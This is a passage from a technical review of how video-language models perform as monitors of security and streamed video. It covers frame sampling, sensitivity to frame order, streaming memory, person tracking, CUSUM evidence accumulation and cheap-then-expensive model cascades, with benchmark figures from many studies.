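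Accuracy also fell on longer videos, which is a concern for shop monitoring. Seed-2.0-Pro scored over 41% on videos shorter than 20 seconds, 33.7% on those between 20 seconds and a minute, and 4.8% on those longer than three minutes. Only 21 videos were that long, so 4.8% is one correct answer, but all 34 models averaged just 4.2% on them, so the drop wasn't limited to one model.

Wider gaps between frames are probably part of the explanation. The longest video lasted 560 seconds, so 128 frames spread over it are 4.4 seconds apart. But Gemini-3.1-Pro, which took the videos directly at a nominal eight frames a second, also answered only one of the 21 questions correctly. Finding half a second of relevant footage in several minutes of video seems difficult in itself.

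Seed-2.0-Pro's first place depended on how ByteDance's own software prepared the video, and the number of frames the model received can't be determined from the software's logs. When the model was given one frame per second, up to 64 frames, its accuracy dropped from 39.6% to 24.0%. With the same change, the smaller Seed-2.0-Lite rose from 31.3% to 33.1% and overtook it. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how a monitor will perform on different frames, and anyone choosing a model should test it with the sampling they intend to use.

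### Choosing frames by their content

A monitor can select frames by relevance instead of spacing them evenly. In query-driven selection, a small image model such as CLIP scores every candidate frame by how well it matches a question, and the large model receives the best matches. For the question "Does anyone open the till?", these would mostly be frames that show the till. Adaptive keyframe sampling (AKS) balances how well frames match the question against spreading them across the video. A.I.R. goes back over the video in several rounds.

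Liu and colleagues compared CLIP-based versions of AKS and A.I.R. with uniform sampling, using 64 frames each time. Neither method helped consistently. Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 24.0% to 24.9% with AKS and 25.0% with A.I.R., while Qwen3.6-27B's fell from 21.4% to 21.2% with AKS and 20.5% with A.I.R. Uniform sampling covered 582 of the 609 necessary events, compared with 567 for AKS and between 559 and 562 for A.I.R. With a fixed budget, adding frames around one event leaves fewer for the rest of the video, and half of the sampled questions depended on more than one event.

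Better frame selection could not have helped much in this test. Half the videos were about eight seconds long or shorter, so uniform sampling already covered 96% of the events. In a ten-minute video, uniform sampling would catch only about 11% of one-second events, and even a mediocre selector might do better. But good selection would not have been enough for these models to do well. For 43 questions, the 64 frames included every frame of the source video, and the three models answered only 5, 9 and 13 of them correctly.

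*Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a more flexible method that Google has since released, in which the model itself chooses which parts of a video to load and at what frame rate, and can return to a part at a higher rate. Doshi and Lučić report up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy than with a fixed rate, with the largest savings on long videos. These are best-case figures from general video benchmarks. Some of the saving comes from using transcripts to find the relevant part, which wouldn't work on silent security footage.

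Frames that each look ordinary are harder to select. A selector that scores frames separately can't distinguish a theft from a return any better than an image checker can. It only has to include the right frames, since the large model can make the judgement, but there may be too many innocent matches to fit in the frame budget. Suppose an hour of footage contains 50 moments when someone's hand is near a bag. A budget of 64 frames allows about one frame for each, too few to show which way the item is moving. The selector could instead send eight runs of eight consecutive frames, but then the large model would never receive the other 42 moments.

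Some steps in a harmful sequence don't match any useful question for selecting frames. A selector could pick out a thief walking past the tills only if it had already detected that this person hid something. An omission, such as leaving a stove on, matches no frame, so evenly spaced frames of the stove are the better choice.

A model that searches the video itself could in principle find the concealment first and then follow the same person to the tills. It would still need some initial sign that the moment deserved attention. Doshi and Lučić suggest detecting anomalies by re-reading "interesting time windows" at a higher rate, but a few ordinary-looking frames may not prompt the model to do so. They report no separate results for such events. In its developer guide, Google recommends the fixed-rate mode "when every frame matters".

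Models are also poor at locating brief events even when the input includes frames that show them. Liu and colleagues asked three open models to mark when the necessary events in each video began and ended. About 97% of the events had at least one frame in the input, but the models located all the necessary events for at most 10% of the questions. These models were much weaker than the best now available, so a current Gemini model may do considerably better.

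When harm looks ordinary, movement is probably a better guide to which frames to sample than their resemblance to a question. In a cascade like Paza, the tracking software could detect a hand going from a shelf to a bag and trigger the large model to process the next few seconds at a higher frame rate. At four frames a second, 64 frames cover 16 seconds, which is enough to show where the item went.

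## Whether video models use the order of the frames they are given

After a monitor samples several frames of a hand moving an item between a shelf and a bag, the model must still determine which way the item went. In a test by Cao and colleagues, X-CLIP gave shuffled clips the same scores as the originals. Video language models have a different design, and information about frame order does reach them. It is hard to measure how much they use it, because many tests of video understanding contain few questions that depend on order.

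### How order reaches the answer, and where it can get lost

A video language model consists of a visual encoder, a language model, and a projector that connects them. The encoder divides each frame into patches and turns each patch into an embedding. Models typically apply an image encoder such as CLIP to one frame at a time, as Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *What Happens When*. Embeddings made from a single frame can't show the direction in which the scene is changing.

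Some models encode frames in short groups, so that an embedding can record a little movement. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, tested Qwen models, which do this, and Molmo2, which encodes every frame separately. Embeddings of grouped frames may still lose the direction of movement. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares the embeddings of kitchen clips with those of the same clips played backwards, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point the same way. The similarity was 0.37 for the encoder V-JEPA 2 and 0.85 for the encoder VideoPrism, so a language model attached to VideoPrism would get much less information about the direction of movement than one attached to V-JEPA 2.

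The projector converts the embeddings into tokens for the language model. Many systems also compress the video around this point, for example by averaging neighbouring patches or frames. Averaging two frames removes their order, just as symmetric pooling removes the order of a whole clip, but it keeps the order of the pairs. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) tests whether models can tell forward from backward playback. Luan and colleagues cite it as evidence that the projector is a bottleneck for information about time.

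The language model then combines the tokens through attention. In simplified form, attention computes a weighted average over all the tokens j:

output = Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

Here q is a list of numbers computed from the token the model is processing, and kⱼ and vⱼ are lists computed from token j. Reordering the tokens changes neither sum, so this step alone does not depend on their order. Designers therefore add position codes, which change the weights according to each token's position in the sequence. Some models also receive a time for each frame. Language models also usually let each token draw only on earlier ones, which gives later layers more information about the order.

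The design allows the model to use frame order, but training determines whether it does. If most of the training questions can be answered from a single frame, training does little to teach the model to compare frames.

### When a familiar story replaces the video

A model can also give the right order without getting it from the frames. Ahn and colleagues showed GPT-4o a video in which someone arranges stones and pine needles, lights the needles and ends up with ashes. The model listed these events correctly, but it gave the same answer when the researchers swapped the first and last events so that the ashes came first.

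They repeated this with hundreds of instructional videos and three closed models from 2024, asking the models to put between three and six described events in order. On one dataset, the models got the whole order right for 33% to 41% of the original videos, but for only 1.8% to 2.6% of the rearranged ones. Across both datasets, when a model was right about the original video and wrong about the rearranged one, it had given the same answer for both versions in 78% to 93% of cases.

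These models could recover order when there was no familiar story to follow. Ahn and colleagues also joined clips of unrelated actions into single videos. With four actions, GPT-4o listed the full sequence correctly 80% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 78% and people 85%. With eight actions, GPT-4o scored 52%, Gemini 59% and people 80%. The joined clips were probably also easier because they had abrupt cuts and easily named actions, but the results suggest that GPT-4o could have detected that the ashes came first and instead answered based on how campfires usually burn.

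This error is worrying in a monitor because when the order of events makes them harmful, it is often because they depart from the usual sequence, as when someone opens a pressure cooker before releasing the pressure. A model that fills in the usual sequence would describe the dangerous version as the safe one.

### Swapping two neighbouring frames

Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026), in *What's the Catch?*, built a test called TimeCatch that uses the smallest possible change of order, a swap of two neighbouring frames. They took sequences of four to eight frames showing colliding objects, road traffic or competitive dives, and made this swap in half of them. Five open models, most with seven or eight billion parameters, had to say whether a swap had happened. In a separate task, every sequence contained a swap and the models had to find it. As a control, the researchers ran both tasks with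 one frame replaced by random noise instead of two frames swapped.

| Task | Best score by any model on any dataset | People, by dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a swap (chance 50%) | 57.4% | 75.0–91.7% |
| Locate the swap | 43.2% | 83.3–88.9% |
| Detect a noise frame (chance 50%) | 99.6% | Not tested |
| Locate the noise frame | 99.4% | Not tested |

On one of the collision datasets, no model scored above 51.9% at detecting swaps. Making the task easier had limited effect. Swaps between very different frames were only slightly easier to detect than swaps between similar ones, so the models weren't failing just because the change was hard to see. Detection stayed near chance with sequences of up to 16 frames. Rewording the question made little difference, and letting the model reason before answering helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Removing a text description of the scene often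 helped a little, perhaps because the description distracted the model from the frames.

Hradil and Sánchez Villegas compared four versions of Qwen3-VL and found that detection of the swap improved with model size, particularly between the versions with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. Swap detection improved less than noise detection did, and the larger versions weren't consistently better at locating the swap.

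The 43.2% score for locating swaps is closer to chance than the published chance levels of 4% to 13% indicate. Those levels appear to assume a guess at any two frames, but the prompt specified that the swapped frames were neighbours. A four-frame sequence has only three neighbouring pairs, so a model that always named the middle pair would be right a third of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B came close to doing this, as it tended to answer position 2 wherever the swap was.

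The control also has weaknesses. Random noise is far more conspicuous than a swap, as the researchers acknowledge, so the gap between the two tasks exaggerates how much trouble the models have with order specifically. On the diving sequences, four of the five models detected noise only 72% to 77% of the time, which suggests some general trouble with sequences of images.

A shop monitor's job is also different, because it has to tell apart physically natural sequences, such as hiding an item and returning it, rather than notice physically odd ones. A model might manage that while missing a single swap. A closer test of this ability is to ask models questions about videos and then shuffle all the frames, provided that the questions depend on order.

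### Why shuffling often changes so little

Ahn and colleagues ran such a shuffle test with two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, an open model. They report that both kept over 82% of their accuracy across nine standard benchmarks, though their table gives figures for only eight. On one benchmark of long videos, both did slightly better with the frames shuffled. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B on 51 benchmarks and found that the models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled.

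It is tempting to conclude that the models ignore order. But a question about the colour of a car has the same answer in any order, and a perfect model would get it right after shuffling. Suppose a share r of the questions depend on order, and a model scores a on them with the frames in order and c, the chance level, with the frames shuffled. If shuffling doesn't affect the other questions, then:

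loss of accuracy = r × (a − c)

The loss is small if the model is bad at using order (a is close to c) or if few questions need it (r is close to zero). The overall score doesn't show which. For instance, if 10% of a benchmark's four-option questions depend on order, a perfect model would fall from 100% to 92.5% and a model that ignored order would lose nothing, so both would easily clear the 82% mark.

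Song and colleagues' audit suggests that r is often small. On 35 of 115 benchmarks, models came close to their full-video accuracy without any frames, using only the answer options, the question or other questions from the same benchmark. On many others, a single frame or written captions were enough. Seven of the benchmarks whose creators claimed they test reasoning about time could not be solved with any of the earlier shortcuts. On six of those seven, shuffling the frames cut accuracy by at least a quarter.

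Other tests whose questions depend on frame order show similar losses. In *VIRA-Bench*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked models about online tutoring videos, including whether a teacher's action had prompted a pupil's response. Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy on such questions by 12 to 19 percentage points in the five models they tested this way. Liu and colleagues found that shuffling had a much larger effect on counting questions than on questions about whether something happened. But in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) found that order hardly affected accuracy at naming emotions. They take this as a sign that the models represent time poorly. That may be right, but the models may also not need the order, since a single frame of a smiling face is enough to answer the question.

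Results on TVBench, a benchmark designed to require order, suggest that newer models have become better at using frame order. Ahn and colleagues' figures imply that the smaller LLaVA-OneVision model's score fell from 45% to about 38% when they shuffled the frames. In Luan and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 56.1% to 37.6%. The two teams used somewhat different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough, but the newer model lost its whole advantage when the frames were shuffled.

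A model that uses frame order to answer questions may still not notice when something goes wrong. For *Watch, Don't Glance*, Hanif, Khan and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 clips of things such as gears, pouring liquids and chess pieces, with questions that mostly depend on how the scene changes. Shuffling the frames lowered the scores of the two strongest of three tested models by about 10 points. The drop might have been larger if the clips hadn't shown a clock, which could help a model recover the original order. Many security recordings also show a clock, which could hide a monitor's dependence on order in a shuffle test.

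Hanif and colleagues tested eleven models on clips, some of which contained exactly one forbidden event, such as an illegal chess move. None of the models could detect these events reliably. Some almost always answered that nothing was wrong, and others raised many false alarms. All were open models, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the result doesn't show what a stronger model could do with time to reason. Still, detecting a forbidden event is closer to a monitor's job than answering ordinary questions about a video.

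### Rewards for right answers don't necessarily teach order

In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) examined whether training a model on questions about events teaches it to use the order of frames. They used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model generates eight answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. They trained four open models on synthetic videos of collisions, on puzzles made from real videos (such as putting shuffled segments back in order), or on a mixture. They then tested the models with eight frames in order, with the same frames shuffled, and with no frames.

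In 38 of 41 combinations of model, training and test set, the 95% interval for the advantage of showing frames in their true order included zero. About two of the 41 intervals would exclude zero by chance even if order never mattered, so three is not many. The clearest exception was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL trained on the synthetic questions, which scored 12.4 points higher with the frames in order (95% interval 2.7 to 22.0).

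Some of the improvement from training had nothing to do with the video. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the collision questions rose from 37.1% to 41.9% with frames in order, but from 17.1% to 27.6% with no frames. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model may have just learned to give its answers in the required form. After training only on synthetic videos, its score on one test of real videos fell from 70.7% to 44.0%.

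The 38 intervals don't establish that the models are insensitive to frame order. A typical interval was about ten points wide, so the study could easily have missed an advantage of three or four points. Shuffled frames also retain physical clues, such as where objects end up, and the researchers didn't check each question to see whether shuffling removed the evidence for its answer. As before, the models may have ignored order, or the questions may not have needed it.

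### Training data that can't be solved without order

Luan and colleagues designed their training data to remove this ambiguity. Suppose a model has to learn whether an object is speeding up or slowing down, but the clips of objects speeding up happen to be shorter. The model can get every answer right from the length of the clip. To prevent this, the unordered collection of frames, M, must be equally likely under either answer:

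P(M | question, speeding up) = P(M | question, slowing down)

If this holds, no method that ignores frame order can do better than always choosing the more common answer. The simplest way to meet this condition is to pair each kind of clip with its reverse. For example, a clip of a ball speeding up from left to right, played backwards, shows a ball slowing down from right to left, with exactly the same frames. Retro-Actions used the same method with hand gestures. The bag and shelf also form a natural pair of this kind.

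Constant speed has no opposite, so for answers like this the researchers instead matched the start, end and path of the movement. For questions about how often an object moves back and forth, they made clip length independent of the count.

They generated 4,000 synthetic clips in this way and used them to train small additions to the language model, leaving the encoder and projector unchanged. To stop the model from forgetting how to handle ordinary footage, they also trained it to keep its original answers on 2,140 real videos. They then tested it on TOMATO, a benchmark of questions about movement:

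| Model | Frames in order | Shuffled | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 32.1% | 23.3% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 54.6% | 25.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 33.6% | 24.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 48.6% | 24.3% | 23.7% |

The original models had a weak ability to use frame order, and training made it much stronger. The trained models lose 24 to 30 points when the frames are shuffled or reversed, compared with about 9 for the original models. The original models had only about 9 points to lose, though, because guessing would score 20% to 24% on the types of question for which Luan and colleagues give a chance level. On TVBench, where the original models started higher, they lost 13 to 19 points from shuffling and 22 to 27 from reversal.

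Training with ordered clips raised average accuracy over four benchmarks by 4.9 to 7.6 points across three main models, while the same training with shuffled clips changed it by less than one point, which supports the claim that order was responsible. The trained models also followed the direction of playback more often. When the researchers reversed clips whose answer had an opposite, such as "speeding up", two trained models chose the opposite answer 54.5% and 47.3% of the time, compared with 19.9% and 25.8% for their untrained versions.

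Training directly on order was less effective. Teaching Qwen3.5-9B to tell forward from backward clips raised its average by only 0.1 points, and the model never did better than chance on that task. Training it to unscramble segments added 3.0 points. Letting the model reason at length without this training added 3.3 points but used thousands of extra tokens per answer.

Luan and colleagues chose their training tasks with the four benchmarks in mind, which probably inflated the results. But accuracy also rose from 25.0% to 42.7% on TimeBlind, a held-out test where chance is 6.25%. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that produce video embeddings. Training improved these models' ability to separate opposite actions by 10.7 and 12.6 points on two datasets, and shuffling the frames removed essentially all of the gain.

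The main drawback for a monitor is that the training reduced accuracy at counting repeated movements, by 4.4 to 8.7 points in one benchmark, even though the synthetic clips included counting. The control trained on shuffled clips declined by a similar amount, so the training in general seems to be the cause. A monitor trained this way might get better at telling a theft from a return but worse at counting visits to a door.

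### Information that the model has but doesn't report

To find where order was lost, Luan and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from the numbers in one layer of a model. If a probe succeeds, that layer contains the information in an accessible form, even if the model's answer doesn't reflect it. They used 164 real clips of things speeding up or slowing down, and tested each probe on source videos it hadn't been trained on.

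Before training, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-VL-8B already computed the change in speed but did not use it in their answers. In Qwen3.5-9B, a probe could read the right answer from the video tokens in the middle layers 84% of the time. At the point where the model produces its answer, the probe's accuracy was 83% in an early layer but only 60% in the last. The model itself chose the right answer of two 52% of the time, which is about chance. After training, the information persisted to the final layers and the model chose correctly 90% of the time. Results for Qwen3-VL-8B were similar.

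*Before It Fades* (2026) describes a method that restores information about time to the language model without training. The method should suit this problem, but in Luan and colleagues' comparison it raised average accuracy by only 0.1 points in each of the two Qwen models and by 1.8 points in Molmo2.

Molmo2, which encodes each frame separately, had a different problem. Before training, probes reached at most 66% accuracy anywhere in its language model. After training, they reached 89%, and the model chose correctly 90% of the time, although its encoder had not changed. The language model had learned to detect the change in speed by comparing frames.

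The probe figures are uncertain by about seven points either way because they come from only 164 clips. A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Removing the directions that the probes had used changed the models' choices by at most 1.2 points.

### Training judges to put order into their verdicts

A monitor usually has to give a verdict on one video, which is harder for models than comparing two possibilities. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B on the order of two events. It scored 64% when asked which came first, 62% when choosing between two descriptions with opposite orders, and 52% when judging each description separately. In every format, it distinguished descriptions with the right events from those with a wrong one more than 90% of the time.

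The researchers measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" for each description. They split the scores for a correct description, s⁺, and its reordered version, s⁻, into two parts:

b = (s⁺ + s⁻) / 2 and δ = s⁺ − s⁻

The gap δ measures the model's preference for the correct order, and the midpoint b measures its general tendency to answer yes about that video. The midpoint varied about twice as much between videos as the gap did, so a false description of one video could easily score higher than a true description of another. Subtracting the midpoint raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.69. A monitor with a single threshold for all its cameras would have the same problem, and it could subtract the midpoint only if it had both descriptions to compare.

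Choi and colleagues' solution, TemporalJudge, makes its own training data. A model describes three segments from a video, taken in their original order, and the system discards records in which the descriptions don't clearly match their own segments. It joins the remaining descriptions into a true account of the video, then swaps pairs of them to create false accounts with the same events in the wrong order. Training pushes the true account's score above the scores of the false ones. Because the true and false accounts concern the same video, b cancels out and the model has to learn from δ. Another part of the training teaches the model not to accept events that never happened.

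After this training, the average AUC for order on three test sets rose from 0.717 to 0.790 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and by 0.155 and 0.090 for two other open models. Training with randomly assigned orders instead lowered it to 0.497, so the gain depended on the correct orders. These AUCs are pooled, meaning they compare descriptions across all the videos. The within-video AUC, which compares only descriptions of the same video, rose by just 0.019 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Most of the benefit therefore came from making verdicts on different videos more comparable, and the model became only slightly better at ranking the true order above a false one. More comparable verdicts are still useful to a monitor, which has to apply one threshold to all videos.

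Training on order also helped the models judge whether an event came in the first or second half of a video. The average AUC rose from 0.797 to 0.917 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and by 0.096 and 0.108 for the other two models. It helped much less with duration and counting. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the AUC for judging how often something happened stayed at 0.52, and judgements of duration got slightly worse on two of the three test sets but improved on the third. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that models that score video quality also have trouble with shuffled clips, so the weakness isn't confined to judges of written descriptions.

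### The missing tests of the strongest models

Almost all of this evidence concerns open models with fewer than 35 billion parameters. GPT-6, Gemini 4 and the Claude models of autumn 2026 appear to have no published shuffle tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash, in Song and colleagues' audit, seems to be the most recent closed model with one. The median of 96% mostly reflects benchmarks that don't require frame order.

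The strongest models may well do much better. Song and colleagues selected 840 difficult questions from benchmarks, a quarter of them about time, and gave every model the same input. Claude Opus 5 outscored every open model by more than 37 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the open models, because the researchers had removed questions that two small Qwen models could answer under various conditions. It also doesn't show how much of Claude's lead depends on frame order, because a model can also do better on hard video questions by recognising small objects or reasoning better about a few frames.

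## Carrying evidence forward in a live stream

The tests of frame order gave each model a complete clip. A live monitor receives frames as they arrive and has to raise an alarm while someone can still act on it. It can't hold every past frame in a form a model can process, so it has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what will matter. By the time the shopper reaches the tills, the frames that show them hiding the item may be ten minutes old.

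The monitor also has to keep up with the camera. *PARSEE-VAD* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that scores two seconds of video at a time, taking 1.37 seconds on average. An event at the start of a two-second interval therefore gets its score about 3.4 seconds later. The paper also reports that an earlier system, *MoniTor* (2025), took 5.9 seconds to process each 0.6 seconds of video. At that speed, a minute of footage takes almost ten minutes to process.

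### What each kind of memory loses

| Memory | What it keeps | What it loses | What remains when the shopper reaches the tills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate windows | The last few seconds | Everything earlier, and links across window boundaries | Nothing |
| Overlapping windows | The last few seconds, with links between neighbouring windows | Everything older than one window | Nothing |
| Compressed visual memory | A reduced version of older frames | Small details, and the order of events that it merges | Perhaps a blurred trace of someone at a shelf |
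| Written event record | The time and order of each event described | Anything the description left out or got wrong | "Put item in bag, 14:02", if the model described it that way |

Non-overlapping windows are the simplest to build, but they often separate related steps. If a monitor cuts the stream into five-second windows, two steps three seconds apart fall in the same window only 40% of the time. With overlapping windows that each last L seconds and start every s seconds, any two moments up to L − s seconds apart share at least one window. Wang and colleagues' windows span about 2.7 seconds and start every 2 seconds, so only steps up to 0.7 seconds apart are guaranteed to share one.

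Longer windows give more context, but as *MoniTor* points out, they delay alarms if the system waits for each window to end. Updating a long window frequently avoids this delay but takes much more computation. With a ten-minute window and an update every two seconds, the model would process each frame 300 times unless it reused earlier work. *ESOM* (2026) describes a detector that reuses stored results where neighbouring windows overlap and summarises older windows as text.

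Compressed visual memory covers a longer period. The surveillance system in *ReactVAU* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) keeps 729 tokens for the current frame and 128 for each of twelve recent ones. It compresses everything older into event summaries of 64 tokens each and can store 32 of them, for a total of 2,048 tokens. When the memory is full, the system merges neighbouring summaries, starting with those that are old or similar. After an eight-hour shift, each summary would cover fifteen minutes on average. If someone concealing an item looked like an ordinary shopper, the system would probably merge that moment with the shopping around it.

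Some detectors instead keep a single running state that every frame updates and that gradually fades. A simple version is m = a × (previous m) + (1 − a) × x, where x is the new frame's signal. With a = 0.9, a steady signal takes 7 frames to raise m past half the signal's strength, and m halves about 7 frames after the signal stops. With a = 0.99, both take 69 frames. A longer memory makes the detector slower to react and more likely to miss short events. *Strictly Causal Streaming Video Anomaly Detection with a Theoretically-Grounded State-Space Core* (2026) analyses this relationship for a larger family of models.

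Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveStarPro*, measured how recall declines with time by asking about details from long videos and grouping the questions by how long ago the evidence had appeared. VideoLLM-online, which uses a sliding window, answered 41.2% correctly for evidence less than ten minutes old, 18.6% at ten to thirty minutes and 6.4% beyond that. LiveStarPro, which stores old events in a searchable tree, scored 63.4%, 49.7% and 37.2% for the same ranges.

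The two systems differ in more than memory, so LiveStarPro's predecessor, LiveStar, is a fairer comparison. It scored 59.5%, 33.0% and 21.1%, so the tree seems to add about 16 points once the evidence is more than ten minutes old. LiveStarPro still missed over a third of the questions about recent evidence.

Keeping earlier frames can also confuse a model about the present. In *Revisiting Compact Streaming Video Memory*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 440 videos in which something changes, such as a drive that begins by day and ends at night. At the end of each video, they asked about the earlier state and the current one. A model that received only the five latest frames was right about the current state 50.5% of the time and the earlier state 23.9%. With ReKV, which retrieves stored frames for every question, accuracy was 33.2% on the current state and 48.4% on the earlier one.

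The model with five frames answered both questions correctly for only 4.8% of the videos, compared with 7.0% when it had no video at all. The best existing memory method reached 15.2%, and the researchers' own method, StreamLoG, reached 22.0%. These tests used a model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do much better. But a shop monitor has a similar task, because it must connect earlier footage of an item going into a bag with current footage of a person walking past the tills empty-handed.

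Systems differ in how far their memory can shrink before it fails. *StreamMeCo* (2026) reports that accuracy on long videos drops significantly once compression exceeds 50%, although a better retrieval method recovered much of the loss. Kim and colleagues kept most of the recall with about a sixteenth of the original storage.

Retrieval works best when the old evidence stands out. *StreamFlow* (2026) describes a 79-minute surveillance video in which the system's medium-term memory covered only the last six minutes. The system retrieved footage of a fire and emergency vehicles from about an hour earlier and correctly identified an explosion. Retrieval would be much harder if the evidence were a hand near a bag in an hour of footage showing similar hand movements.

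A written record takes far less storage and keeps the order of events explicit. But a person or model has to describe each event before its importance is clear. If the model writes "customer browses shelf" while the customer hides an item, no later stage can recover the theft from the text. Wang and colleagues similarly object that text memory discards visual detail and depends on the model's wording. Storing a short clip or a few stills with each entry would let a later stage check the description.

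### Linking events to one person

The record also has to link each event to the right person. Tracking software draws a box around everyone in a frame, predicts where each box will move, and matches the boxes in the next frame to those predictions by position and often by appearance. Positions don't carry over between cameras, so the software has to compare clothing and build, and can also check whether the person took a plausible time to walk from one view to the other.

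Suppose the shopper, labelled person 17, hides an item and walks behind a pillar. The tracker loses the match and labels the same shopper person 42 on the other side. The record now shows that person 17 hid an item and never left, and that person 42 walked past the tills without hiding anything. Neither has completed a theft, so the monitor raises no alarm, even though it detected both steps. If the label 17 instead jumped to someone passing by, the monitor would flag an innocent customer.

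These errors accumulate along a route. If the shopper's path involves five handovers between cameras and the software gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. The stolen item is even harder to follow because it disappears from view when the shopper hides it in a bag. The monitor then has to treat the item as part of the bag, and follow the bag if the shopper hands it to a friend.

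A monitor can limit the damage from a lost track by keeping it open for a while and listing possible continuations, with pictures for a guard or a larger model to compare. It can also attach evidence to places. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) describes a method that keeps a separate running total for each region. A total for a back door would persist when a track breaks and would add up a prowler's repeated visits, but it would also add up visits by four unrelated people.

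### Adding up weak evidence

The standard way to keep such a total is the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. After each window, the monitor computes

S = max(0, previous S + log-likelihood ratio)

The log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of the probability of the window's evidence if harm is under way, divided by its probability otherwise. It is positive for suspicious evidence and negative for reassuring evidence. A value of 0.8 means the evidence is about 2.2 times as likely if harm is under way as if it is not.

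Suppose a monitor raises an alarm if a single window reaches 2, or if S reaches 3.5. Five windows at 0.8 each never trigger the first alarm but do trigger the second:

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, steady | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | | | | |
| S | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | | | | |
| Evidence, interrupted | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
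| S | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The interrupted sequence contains the same five suspicious windows, but the benign ones between them keep S at 2.0 or below, which is usually desirable. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) argues that isolated odd readings occur in normal operation, and that accumulating evidence distinguishes them from small changes that persist. Without the floor at zero, a quiet night would push S so low that evidence of a burglary at dawn would first have to offset hours of benign evidence.

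A higher alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Stochastic Surveillance Strategies for Spatial Quickest Detection* (2012) gives the expected delay as the time between observations multiplied by the expected number of observations needed. With five-second windows, the steady sequence takes 25 seconds to raise the alarm.

CUSUM suits loitering much better than shoplifting. Suppose the concealment alone brings S to 3.0, and each later window of ordinary shopping lowers it by 0.5. The evidence is gone after six windows, or 30 seconds, but the shopper may not reach the tills for another nine minutes. To detect theft, the monitor needs to record that this person has an unpaid item and clear that record only when they pay for the item or return it.

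The sum also doesn't record which event came first. If opening a pressure cooker counts for 1.5 and releasing the pressure counts for 1.0, the total is 2.5 in either order. The floor at zero can make the total depend on the order of the scores, but the total doesn't show which events produced them. A monitor for order-dependent harm therefore needs event timestamps alongside the sum, or a model that scores the order of events within each window.

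A total of 4.0 is also less conclusive than it looks. Assuming the five windows are independent, the evidence is about 55 times as likely if the shopper is stealing as if they are not. But if one shopper in a thousand steals, the chance that this one is stealing is only about 5%. The windows are also rarely independent. Overlapping windows share frames, and a person may hold the same ambiguous pose for 25 seconds, so adding the scores can count the same evidence five times.

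### Calling the expensive model only when needed

In their follow-up study of streamed AI-generated video, Cao and colleagues measured the savings from a cascade, in which a small network gives each chunk a harm score and a video language model checks the chunk only if the score is high enough. They used 599 streams of 81 frames each, 374 of them from unsafe prompts.

| Chunks that the video model checks | Harmful frames shown per unsafe stream | Frames checked per benign stream |
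|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 |
| All | 0.91 | 80.1 |
| Those with a high cheap score | 2.35 | 5.3 |
| Random ones | 37.20 | 4.8 |

The cascade let through 1.44 more harmful frames per unsafe stream than checking everything, but it checked only a fifteenth as many benign frames and cut checking time from 1.85 seconds per stream to 0.56. The methods ranked in the same order when people, instead of AI models, labelled the harm in 70 complete streams. By their labels, viewers saw 48.6 harmful frames with no monitor, 3.1 with the cascade and 1.2 with checking everything.

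The small network takes only 1.8 milliseconds per chunk because it uses numbers that the video generator has already computed. A security camera has no generator, so its monitor would have to run its own visual encoder all the time and would save slightly less computation.

The cascade also worked less well on harm that lies in a sequence of actions. With a budget of about five benign frames per stream, viewers saw 23% of the harmful frames in those streams (3.27 of 13.95), compared with 4% where the harm was visible in single frames (2.12 of 54.22). Cao and colleagues found that the first-stage score rises later when harm lies in the order of events. Raising the budget to 20 frames reduced the shares to 6% and 2%. The video model recognised the harm once it received the right chunks, so the problem was mostly in the first stage.

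Adding CUSUM to this cascade didn't help. Viewers saw 2.43 harmful frames with it and 2.35 without. It did help when the lightweight score alone decided whether to stop a stream and the threshold was set to interrupt only about 1% of benign streams, reducing exposure from 18.82 harmful frames to 11.61. The researchers explain that CUSUM didn't help the cascade because harm in these streams tends to appear suddenly and then stay, so the first harmful chunk already scores high enough to trigger a check. CUSUM might help more with harm that builds slowly, such as loitering.

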